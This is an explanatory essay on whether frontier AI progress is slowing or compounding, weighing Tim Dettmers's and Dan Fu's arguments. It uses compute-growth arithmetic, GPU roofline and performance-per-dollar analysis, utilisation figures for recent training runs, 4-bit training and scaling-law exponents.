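# Is AI progress slowing or compounding? How to read the evidence

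## The two readings of AI progress in 2025 and what each predicts

The dispute over whether AI progress is slowing or compounding is about how fast the most capable AI systems improve and what sets that speed. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. At the end of 2025, informed people disagreed about that year's progress. Some thought that each gain took more resources than the last and that physical and economic limits were close. Others thought that engineering gains were making the next ones easier and that there was a great deal of computing hardware nobody was using well.

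A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. Most of the arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips first sold for video-game graphics.

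A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute, model size or data grows. The curves are smooth but flatten, so each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Developers can also get more from the same compute by improving the data, training methods or model design. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures these gains by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability.

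People in this debate often confuse two costs. *Cost at the frontier* is what it costs to get the best result available at a given date. The *price of a fixed capability* is what it costs, over time, to get a result that was possible earlier. Frontier cost can rise in the same year that the price of last year's results falls sharply, so a chart of only one is weak evidence about whether progress is slowing.

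### What 2025 brought

Reasoning models were the main technical change of the year. Developers train them to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI introduced the approach with its o1 model in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, and the other leading developers soon had reasoning models of their own. In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The training method works best on *verifiable tasks*, where a program can quickly check whether the model succeeded. Reasoning models also use more inference compute for each answer.

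Coding agents came next. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a job. The software around it (tools, memory, prompts, budget) is its *harness*. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Tim Dettmers, 2026) gives a sense of how fast this area moved. When Dettmers started working on agents in August 2024, the best closed models solved about 30% of SWE-bench, a test in which a model has to fix real bugs in public software projects. An open model with 8 billion parameters solved almost none. The small model kept misspelling function names, and replacing them with the nearest real names raised its score from 0% to 7%. Closing tags it had left open raised the score to 14%, and further repairs to the harness raised it to 24%. When he came back from a long health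 break in 2025, newer open models were making mostly correct tool calls by themselves, but he lacked training data.

Other releases made a weaker impression. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet, to a lukewarm response. GPT-5, released in August, did well on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), but many people had expected a visible leap after waiting more than two years for a successor to GPT-4. Users complained about uneven answers and about losing an older model they liked, which OpenAI restored within days. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December, were stronger releases.

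Even the strong releases did not settle which reading was right. Dettmers wrote in a Twitter thread that Gemini might signal a plateau, and many people replied that the same model showed scaling at work. The reasoning models also fit both readings. They made answers more expensive, which fits rising costs, but they came from a new training method, which fits better engineering. Readers' conclusions also depended on their baseline, since the models of late 2025 were far ahead of GPT-4 in 2023 but mostly a modest step beyond the models of three months earlier.

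Prominent people in the field were divided in the same way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun, before he left Meta, said that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports both views but notes that the sceptics had little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon and were relying on something closer to a hunch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in an October 2025 lecture covered by R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He described scaling laws as empirical observations, like Moore's law, and said that this one had already begun to fade. The same article reports the opposite view from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who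 said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. Brockman has a commercial interest in the models and offered no measurement, so his figure is mainly evidence of how insiders felt about them.

### Dettmers's case for a limit

Dettmers gave the fullest statement of the slowing reading in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it loosely means a system that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He is an engineer known for his work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on less hardware, and he has spent years working against the limits he describes.

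He starts from the premise that computation is physical. A processor has to combine nearby pieces of information and fetch others from further away. With smaller transistors, combining information takes very few resources. Fetching it has improved much less because, on his account, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. He points to caches, the small memories inside a processor. The smallest and largest use the same technology, yet the large ones are slower because their data is further from the core. Most of a chip's area now goes to memory. He says a manufacturer could put ten exaflops of arithmetic (ten billion billion operations a second) on one chip, but it would be useless because nobody could feed it data fast enough.

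Dettmers applies the same reasoning to model design. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between processing each piece of text locally and pooling information from distant pieces, a step known as attention. He thinks this is about the simplest possible way to do both, and concludes that the transformer is already close to physically optimal. If he is right, new designs could improve on it only slightly.

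He also argues that progress in general needs exponential resources to stay linear. His first reason is that resources take up space, so they interfere with each other more as a project tries to gather more of them in one place and time. His second is that most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones, and a refinement can add only so much, whereas two independent ideas can multiply each other's effect. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out.

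He argues that better GPUs offset this cost for years. Developers needed exponentially more computation, but chips also improved exponentially, so roughly linear spending bought roughly linear gains. He holds that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that every improvement since has come from one-off features that nobody can repeat, such as number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He says improvements at the level of whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027. Spending would then have to grow exponentially to sustain linear gains, so he concludes that "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

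The steps in this argument are not equally well supported. Hardly anyone in the field would deny that each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources, which is close to a restatement of the scaling laws. The claim that the transformer is near its optimum is an expert's judgement, which he states without deriving. He also gives no calculation for the final step, from exponentially growing resource needs to "one, maybe two" years. Resources cannot keep multiplying forever, so there must be a limit, but estimating its date requires figures for how much money, power and manufacturing capacity remain, and the essay has none. His biological parallel has the same gap. He argues that human brains have reached their maximum size because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to feed a larger one. Even if that is true, it shows only that a physical limit can stop growth, not how close silicon is to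 its limit.

Some evidence in the essay points the other way. Dettmers notes that two small Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had reached frontier performance with modest resources, and that he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. He takes this as a warning that expensive infrastructure may become a liability. But small teams can match large ones on little compute only if methods are improving quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a field that has run out of useful ideas. Dettmers could fairly answer that these firms were catching up, and that a falling price for a fixed capability doesn't prove the frontier is moving. The cost of reaching a fixed capability and the cost of advancing the frontier therefore need to be measured separately.

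The title claims more than a slowdown. Dettmers defines true AGI as able to do physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, because factories already have specialised machines, and because most of the unsolved tasks, like sewing sleeves to a T-shirt, are not worth much. By this definition, a system that did every job a person can do at a computer would still not be AGI. Brockman defines AGI as roughly such a system, able to do almost any intellectual task that involves a computer. The two men could agree on every measurement in the next five years and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, so what follows does not rely on the term. The testable part of the essay is its dated claim about the rate of progress.

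Many people expect a sufficiently capable AI to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. Dettmers argues that such a system would need exponentially more resources to keep making progress, just as human researchers do. He says it could fill gaps in capability but could not produce runaway progress at the frontier, because chips, model designs and inference software are all near their optimum already.

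### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered within a week or so in *Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and vice-president of kernels at Together AI, a company that sells access to computing for AI models. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a GPU, and writing fast ones is a specialist skill. His employer profits when software gets more out of a chip, so he has an interest in the question as well as relevant experience.

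Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of Fu's essay from 17 December, begins with how much chip capacity goes unused. *Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload uses; for training, engineers usually report it as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. According to Fu, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20%, and inference often stays in single digits. He sees a chip that is idle most of the time, while Dettmers sees no improvements left to make to the chip itself. The Information reported even lower utilisation at xAI, about 11% across some 500,000 GPUs, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. Low utilisation during inference is not necessarily waste, because generating text mostly means waiting for memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* treats it as natural for that reason. Some of the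 apparent slack is therefore the data-movement problem that Dettmers describes.

Fu also argues that models are a lagging indicator. Developers trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, and no released model had yet been trained on a cluster of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. A disappointing release in August 2025 is therefore evidence about chips installed well before then. Spending also takes time to become computing capacity. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the host noted that the four largest technology companies were due to spend about $600 billion in 2026, enough at rental prices for close to 50 gigawatts of computing. That much capacity was not going to come online that year, so much of the money had to be paying for capacity in later years.

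The lag between hardware and models is a good reason not to read a plateau into the releases of 2025, but it doesn't justify confidence about 2028. If models trail hardware by a year or two, a stall in hardware will take that long to show up in models, so releases could still be good in 2026 even if a stall has already begun.

Finally, Fu argues that present systems are useful enough to matter whatever happens next, giving the example that they can write high-performance GPU kernels with a person guiding them. Usefulness alone doesn't show that progress will continue, since a very useful tool can stop improving. But fast kernels raise GPU utilisation, which is one source of AI progress, so if AI systems help to write them, AI is contributing to its own progress.

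The two titles do not strictly contradict each other, because Dettmers says AGI *will not* happen and Fu says it *can*. Fu shows that there is room for improvement, but not whether anyone will use that room or how long it will last.

### Where the two men agree

Dettmers and Fu are both enthusiastic about coding agents. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a January episode of the MAD Podcast featuring both, describes Fu as saying that agents had crossed a threshold even for kernels, the "final boss" of programming, and that managing them is like managing interns, who need clear context and smaller tasks and should not be trusted blindly. A week earlier, Dettmers had written that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. He disclosed that an AI model working from his dictation produced more than 95% of the wording of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

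His enthusiasm has limits. He spent over 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, then timed himself with and without it and found that plain Gmail was faster. He warned that most other work, unlike software, does not split easily into independent pieces that agents can do in parallel. He added that friends of his at leading AI companies had once expected software engineering to be fully automated very soon, but had mostly changed their minds after trying to automate their own jobs.

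By September 2026 he was describing larger effects. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) writes that with agents, projects that used to take a year of engineering and experiments take weeks, sometimes days. His group set an agent to work on the kernels of its own inference software with a single command and no further feedback, and the agent got a mid-sized model running at 450 tokens (word fragments) a second on a Mac. These are a researcher's reports about his own tools, made at their launch. Even so, the best-known author of the slowing reading now reports evidence for one part of the compounding reading, that AI speeds up the engineering behind AI, and this is compatible with his essay.

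### Adding up the sources of progress

A little arithmetic shows how both can hold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Training compute in turn depends on how much a developer spends, what the money buys, and how much of the purchase does useful work:

$$E = M \times P \times U \times A$$

Here $M$ is spending on training, $P$ is chip performance per dollar, $U$ is utilisation and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Because the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors $g$ multiply too, and the logarithms of those factors add:

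$$\log g_E = \log g_M + \log g_P + \log g_U + \log g_A$$

A capability score $S$ rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$S \approx S_0 + b \log E$$

If effective compute grows by the same factor $g_E$ every year, the score rises in a straight line, by $b \log g_E$ per year. The constant $b$ depends on the units of the score.

This formula expresses Dettmers's principle that linear progress needs exponential resources, and it is part of both readings. The score slows only when the growth factor falls, so the formula alone doesn't imply a slowdown. The two readings disagree about how the four terms will grow. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* addresses all four, arguing that performance per dollar has peaked, gains from better-organised racks will soon be gone, the transformer leaves little for research to improve, and spending can sustain progress for a year or two at most. Fu replies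 that utilisation can still rise a lot and that much of the recent spending is not yet reflected in any model.

The figures in the following table are invented to show how the sum behaves; they are not estimates.

| Illustrative case | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Yearly rise in score, against the starting pace |
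|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 5x | 3x | 15x | 100% |
| Compute growth falls | 2x | 3x | 6x | 66% |
| Compute growth falls and AI help lifts efficiency growth | 2x | 9x | 18x | 107% |
| Compute stops growing | 1x | 3x | 3x | 41% |

When compute growth falls from 5x to 2x a year, effective compute grows 6x a year instead of 15x, and the score rises about 34% more slowly ($\log 6 / \log 15 \approx 0.66$). This is a real slowdown with a physical or economic cause. If AI tools then help researchers enough to lift efficiency growth from 3x to 9x, effective compute grows 18x a year, and the score rises slightly faster than it did before the slowdown. In that case, the compute limit and the compounding are both real, because one lowers compute growth, the other raises efficiency growth, and the score's growth depends on the sum of their logarithms.

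Fivefold growth is at least the right order of magnitude for recent years. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing grew about a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, or about fivefold a year. That estimate includes inference, so it is only a loose guide to training. The same analysis attributes the boom to an overhang of existing resources, such as a large chip industry and a mass of digital text, and expects some of these advantages to fade.

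The formula also helps to weigh the two essays, for example on the claim that chips have stopped improving. Assume that the 5x growth in compute comes from spending that grows 4x a year and performance per dollar that grows 1.25x. If chips stalled completely and spending kept its pace, effective compute would grow 12x a year instead of 15x, and the score would rise about 8% more slowly. Under these assumed figures, progress would slow sharply only if spending growth also faltered. The most important part of Dettmers's case is therefore his argument about spending, for which he gives no numbers.

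Fu's headroom also looks smaller once it is included in the calculation, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Doubling it from 20% to 40% would double effective compute once, equivalent to about three months of progress at the starting pace of 15x a year. Reaching 100%, which nobody expects, would be equivalent to about seven months. Once utilisation stops rising, it adds nothing more to growth. Better utilisation makes every chip cheaper to use and can offset slower growth elsewhere for a while, but a trend that lasts for years needs a term that keeps growing.

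Algorithmic efficiency is the natural candidate, and it is where compounding in the strict sense would come from, with AI improving the research that improves AI. The hypothetical jump from 3x to 9x a year would require researchers with AI help to make two years of their former progress every year, since 9 is 3 squared. Published examples are much smaller. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that AI agents rewrote the kernels for a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, and that the result ran 28% faster than the company's own hand-written version. If a gain like that carried over to frontier training, which is far from certain, it would be worth about a month at the starting pace. Only a steady stream of such gains would add up to a large speedup.

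*Acceleration*, a rise in the rate of progress, requires even faster efficiency growth than steady progress does. To double the starting pace, effective compute would have to grow by 15 squared, or 225x, every year. With compute growing only 2x, efficiency would have to grow more than 110x. Evidence that AI tools are speeding up research therefore doesn't show that the frontier is moving faster, because the tools may only be making up for a slowdown in something else.

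The formula is a simplification. It treats the terms as independent, but researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms, so a chip shortage could also slow efficiency growth. It also leaves out inference, where letting a model work longer can raise its score with no change in training. Finally, the logarithmic relation is approximate and can fail on a particular test while holding across many.

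### What each reading predicts

Evidence can decide between the two readings only where their predictions differ, and their predictions are the same for several of the most quoted facts. Neither Dettmers nor Fu wrote out a full list of predictions, so the table below lists those that follow from their premises and the formula.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a single score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score too near the top for it to separate them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

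| Evidence | If progress is slowing | If progress is compounding | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Performance per dollar stays flat once the one-off features are used up; gains from whole racks end in 2026 or 2027 | Performance per dollar may slow, but clusters of recent chips still lift the next models | Partly |
| Utilisation | Little useful slack remains, because moving data is the true limit | Software gets much more work out of the same chips | No |
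| Cost at the frontier | Rises steeply | Rises | **Yes**, in direction |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls, as small developers catch up | Falls | **Yes** |
| Money, power and chip supply | Growth in training compute drops within one or two years of December 2025 | Growth continues for some years, or drops while efficiency makes up the difference | Partly |
| Single benchmarks | Older tests saturate as models fill gaps | Older tests saturate | **Yes** |
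| ECI | The yearly rise shrinks | The yearly rise holds steady or grows | No |
| Time horizon | Each doubling takes longer than the one before | Doublings keep their pace or come faster | No |
| Usefulness in real work | Agents help a great deal with software and spread slowly elsewhere | Agents help a great deal with software, and the range of work widens as models improve | **Yes** for software; partly elsewhere |
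| AI's effect on AI research | Researchers save time, but algorithmic efficiency grows no faster | Algorithmic efficiency itself grows faster | **Yes** on time saved; no on efficiency |

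## Checking the chip: how much performance is left in the hardware

Part of the idle capacity Fu points to comes from the time it takes to move data, which software cannot eliminate. You can calculate the size of that part for any workload with a short formula and the chip's published specifications.

### Why the arithmetic units wait for data

A GPU's arithmetic units can only work on numbers stored right beside them, where there is little room. The GPU therefore keeps its data in layers, with tiny, fast memories next to the arithmetic units and larger, slower ones further out. NVIDIA's H100 was the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of main memory for it, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s). The chip's link to other GPUs in the same server carries 0.9 TB/s, and its link to the rest of the server carries about 0.13 TB/s.

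Distance slows the outer layers, as it does with caches. Most data from outside the chip also has to enter across its edges, while arithmetic units can fill its whole area. As a chip gets bigger, its area grows faster than the length of its edges.

Engineers capture the effect in the roofline model:

$$R = \min(R_{\text{peak}},\; B \times I)$$

$R$ is the speed a workload can reach, in operations per second. $R_{\text{peak}}$ is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, $B$ is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ is the number of operations the workload performs per byte it reads. Memory bandwidth limits the speed when $I$ is low, so adding arithmetic units doesn't help, while peak arithmetic speed is the limit when $I$ is high.

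NVIDIA advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100. According to a footnote in the chip's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024), that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, and ordinary ("dense") speeds are half as high. Dividing the dense peak of about 989 trillion by the memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second gives 295, so a workload has to perform about 295 operations on every byte to keep the chip fully busy.

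Generating text for one user falls far short of that. At 16 bits, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) takes up two bytes. For every token, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. The formula then gives 3.35 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the peak. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the arithmetic for each token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, but reading the 16 GB of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 209 tokens a second.

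Serving many users at once changes this, because the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to every user's text. The table gives the calculation for the same model on one H100.

| Users served together | Operations per byte | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 209 |
| 32 | 32 | 11% | 6,700 |
| 128 | 128 | 43% | 26,800 |
| 295 | 295 | 100% | 61,800 |
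| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 61,800 |

With up to 295 users, each gets the full 209 tokens a second. Beyond that, users split a fixed total, so at 1,000 users each gets about 62 tokens a second.

Real services do much worse than this because each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for all the text so far (the key-value cache) and rereads them for every new token, and users cannot share them. In a typical 8-billion-parameter design, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens fills 1.3 GB. The parameters leave 64 GB free on the H100, enough for about 49 such conversations. Reading all 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds per step, and the arithmetic units run at under 5% of their peak, the single-digit inference utilisation Fu complains about, even though the memory is running at full speed.

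Software can still help by shrinking the cache, pooling the memory of many GPUs, or using a small predictor to propose several tokens that the main model then checks in one pass. Dettmers notes that large models currently need a large user base to run efficiently, but he expects better inference software to let a small operator serve a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI serves its own. Low inference utilisation therefore reflects both physical limits and unfinished engineering, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

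Training is a cleaner test of Fu's claim. A training run processes thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter, which puts its main calculations well above 295 operations per byte. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between chips and uneven division of the work.

### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Dettmers lists six one-off features to explain the gains in chips since 2018:

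- 16-bit arithmetic
- tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor
- the Tensor Memory Accelerator, which fetches data while the arithmetic units work
- 8-bit arithmetic
- 4-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But chipmakers are running out of smaller number formats. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, four bits 16, and two bits only four.

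The dates weaken his argument, however. NVIDIA's P100 already had high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and Epoch AI's hardware table shows that it ran 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit. The V100 added tensor cores in 2017. Half of the list was therefore on sale before the supposed peak and cannot explain the gains since.

Comparing chips at the same precision removes the effect of the newer formats. The next table shows dense peak speeds per GPU in petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations a second). The data come from Epoch AI's table and NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, the GB300 and Rubin. The GB200 and GB300 belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and Rubin is its successor. The 8-bit Blackwell figures are half of NVIDIA's listed speeds, which appear to assume sparsity.

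| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.12 | – | – | 0.9 |
| H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 3.35 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 |

From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose about 33-fold with no change of format. Memory bandwidth also kept pace with arithmetic better than Dettmers's argument would suggest. Between the H100 and Rubin, bandwidth grew 5.7-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed grew fourfold, so the number of operations needed per byte at 16 bits fell to about 208. At 8 bits, it rose from 591 to 911 because NVIDIA put most of the added arithmetic capacity into low-precision formats.

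Comparing chips at different numerical precisions makes the gains look much larger. Rubin at 4 bits is 35 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but only four times as fast when both run at 16. NVIDIA's developer blog says the GB300 is 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 4-bit speed with 8-bit speed. At equal precision, the GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported NVIDIA's claim that Rubin has five times the GB200's inference performance. That figure counts sparsity for Rubin but not for the GB200; without sparsity on either chip, the ratio is 3.5. The same report listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s.

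Dettmers's claim is about cost, so none of this settles it. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive is no improvement by that measure. The best direct test is Epoch AI's series on chip spending. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't count as a gain. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

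The growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year once buyers moved to Blackwell. In the summer of 2024 there was good evidence for a plateau, but growth sped up within months. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that rests on a single chip generation.

The bit adjustment is imperfect because the GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while a neutral trade would make it only four times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. The 200-fold figure fits the GB300's 4-bit speed, but at 16 bits the gain is closer to 130-fold, or about 24-fold per dollar.

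Even 24-fold overstates progress since 2018, because the P100 had no tensor cores. The V100 was a little over six times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits. If the V100 cost at least as much as the P100, then 16-bit performance per dollar rose at least 3.8-fold from the V100 to the GB300, or about 18% a year over eight years. That is enough to reject a peak in 2018, but it is well below 49%. It also supports a weaker version of Dettmers's point, that new number formats supplied a good part of the recent gains.

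Power use supports him more strongly. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the H100 draws up to 700 watts and the GB300 draws 1,400, and the GB300 improves on the GB200 only in 4-bit speed and memory. The GB300 therefore does only about a quarter more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the H100 did three years earlier. The gain would have been 2.7-fold if it had followed the historical trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

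Prices also include profit, which physical limits don't determine. In Epoch AI's series, Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 has more than four times, while the GB200 has 1.76 times. Google and Amazon design those chips for themselves, so Epoch AI uses the price they pay their manufacturing partners, which is lower than what an outside customer would pay. Even so, the gap suggests that tougher competition could lower the price of computing without any improvement in the chips.

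Rubin is harder to judge because it has no reliable price yet. It would deliver more performance per dollar than the GB200 at 16 bits if it cost less than 1.6 times as much, and at 8 bits if it cost less than 3.5 times as much. NVIDIA says Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter of the GPUs, but labels this a projection.

To keep training compute growing fivefold a year at constant utilisation, spending has to grow 3.4-fold a year if performance per dollar rises 49% a year, and 4.2-fold if it rises 18%. In both cases, more of the growth in compute comes from higher spending than from better chips.

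### What 20% utilisation means

Fu's case for unused capacity rests on model FLOP utilisation. For training, engineers usually estimate it as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6\,N\,D}{G \times t \times F}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $G$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the training time in seconds and $F$ is the peak speed of one chip. The 6 counts operations per parameter per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when training works out how to adjust each parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparisons between tokens in attention.

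DeepSeek published enough about V3 to check Fu's figure. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, a utilisation of 17% against the 8-bit peak or 35% against the 16-bit peak.

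Llama 4 gives a similar result. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU when training Behemoth, the largest model in the family, in 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. That is 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak and 39% of its 16-bit peak. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov puts Behemoth at 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. At Meta's reported speed, that run would take about seven weeks, close to his estimate of a month and a half.

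Fu's 20% is right, but only against the 8-bit peak. That is a fair yardstick, since both developers trained largely in 8 bits, but it makes the two runs look worse than older ones measured against a 16-bit peak. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in 16 bits, and that also comes to about 400 trillion operations a second per chip. Going to 8 bits doubled the theoretical peak, but Meta's achieved speed per chip stayed about the same. The two models' designs also differ, so the format is not the only thing that changed. Fu can still argue from this comparison that nobody has realized the gain yet, and Dettmers that a faster number format on a specification sheet may not make training any faster.

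### Training in four bits

Fu lists 4-bit training as one way to get more from existing chips, while Dettmers considers 4-bit arithmetic the last reduction in precision. Both claims depend on whether a model can learn when its numbers can take so few distinct values.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format compensates for the shortage of available values by scaling them. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the values to suit that block, and a second factor covers the whole array. The block factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number. A pure 4-bit format would save twofold over 8 bits and fourfold over 16, but because of this overhead NVIDIA claims savings of about 1.8-fold and up to 3.5-fold.

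In September 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using this 4-bit format. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. To keep training stable, they left some layers at higher precision and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that rounding errors would tend to cancel. By June 2026, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, described training, inference and video generation in NVFP4 at close to 16-bit accuracy. Both papers come from NVIDIA, which sells the only chips that run the format natively.

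There is some evidence that 4-bit formats are used outside NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis notes that DeepSeek V4 stores most of its expert parameters in 4 bits and its attention in 8. (Such a model divides many of its parameters into "experts" and uses only a few experts for each token.) But a developer can store a finished model in 4 bits without having done the training arithmetic in 4 bits. A 12-billion-parameter training run is a serious test, though much smaller than a frontier run.

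Even if the accuracy holds up at larger scale, the gain in speed will be smaller than the peak figures suggest. For example, if 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of calculations that take up 80% of training time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole run becomes 1.67 times as fast.

### How much time the headroom buys

Doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% is plausible, since Llama 3.1's training reached about 40% of its chips' 16-bit peak. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling would equal about five months of growth, and the full fivefold gain, to 100%, would equal a year. Both periods are longer than in the earlier calculation, which also counted better algorithms.

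A full doubling from 4-bit arithmetic would add another five months, but it is easy to double-count this gain and the gain from higher utilisation. If a developer switches to 4-bit training on a GB200 and achieves no more operations per second than before, measured utilisation halves because the peak has doubled, so the headroom appears to grow even though nothing has improved. Counting operations achieved per second avoids this error. On that basis, doubling utilisation and a true doubling from 4-bit arithmetic would together give a fourfold gain, or about ten months.

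In its summary of Fu's essay, Together AI predicts a larger gain, "the next order of magnitude in performance", from designing software and hardware together. That is a lot to expect for training on existing chips. A run that now reaches 20% of a GB300's 8-bit peak would have to reach 67% of its 4-bit peak to become ten times as fast. New hardware could supply the rest, but that part of the gain would not come from unused capacity in existing chips. The part of Fu's claim that holds up is a one-off reserve worth several months to perhaps a year.

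His point that models lag behind hardware holds up better. According to Epoch AI, spending on the H100 and its close relative the H200 peaked in the third quarter of 2024, two years after the H100's release. Blackwell made up less than 5% of the spending Epoch AI tracked in 2023 and 2024 together, then about two-thirds in 2025. These figures are for sales, and installation adds a further delay. If Rubin follows the H100's course, spending on it will peak around 2028. Models could then keep benefiting from better chips for a year or two after the rack-level gains end, which Dettmers expects to happen in 2026 or 2027.

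## Checking what each gain costs in training and in use

More chips lead to better models only if extra compute still makes a noticeable difference. Scaling laws measure how much extra training compute helps, and they can make the benefit look tiny.

### What a small exponent means

The simplest scaling law has the form

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is training compute, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.05. Halving the error then takes

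$$2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

times the compute. A tenfold increase lowers the error by only 11%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the error falls by about 8% a year, and halving it takes between eight and nine years.

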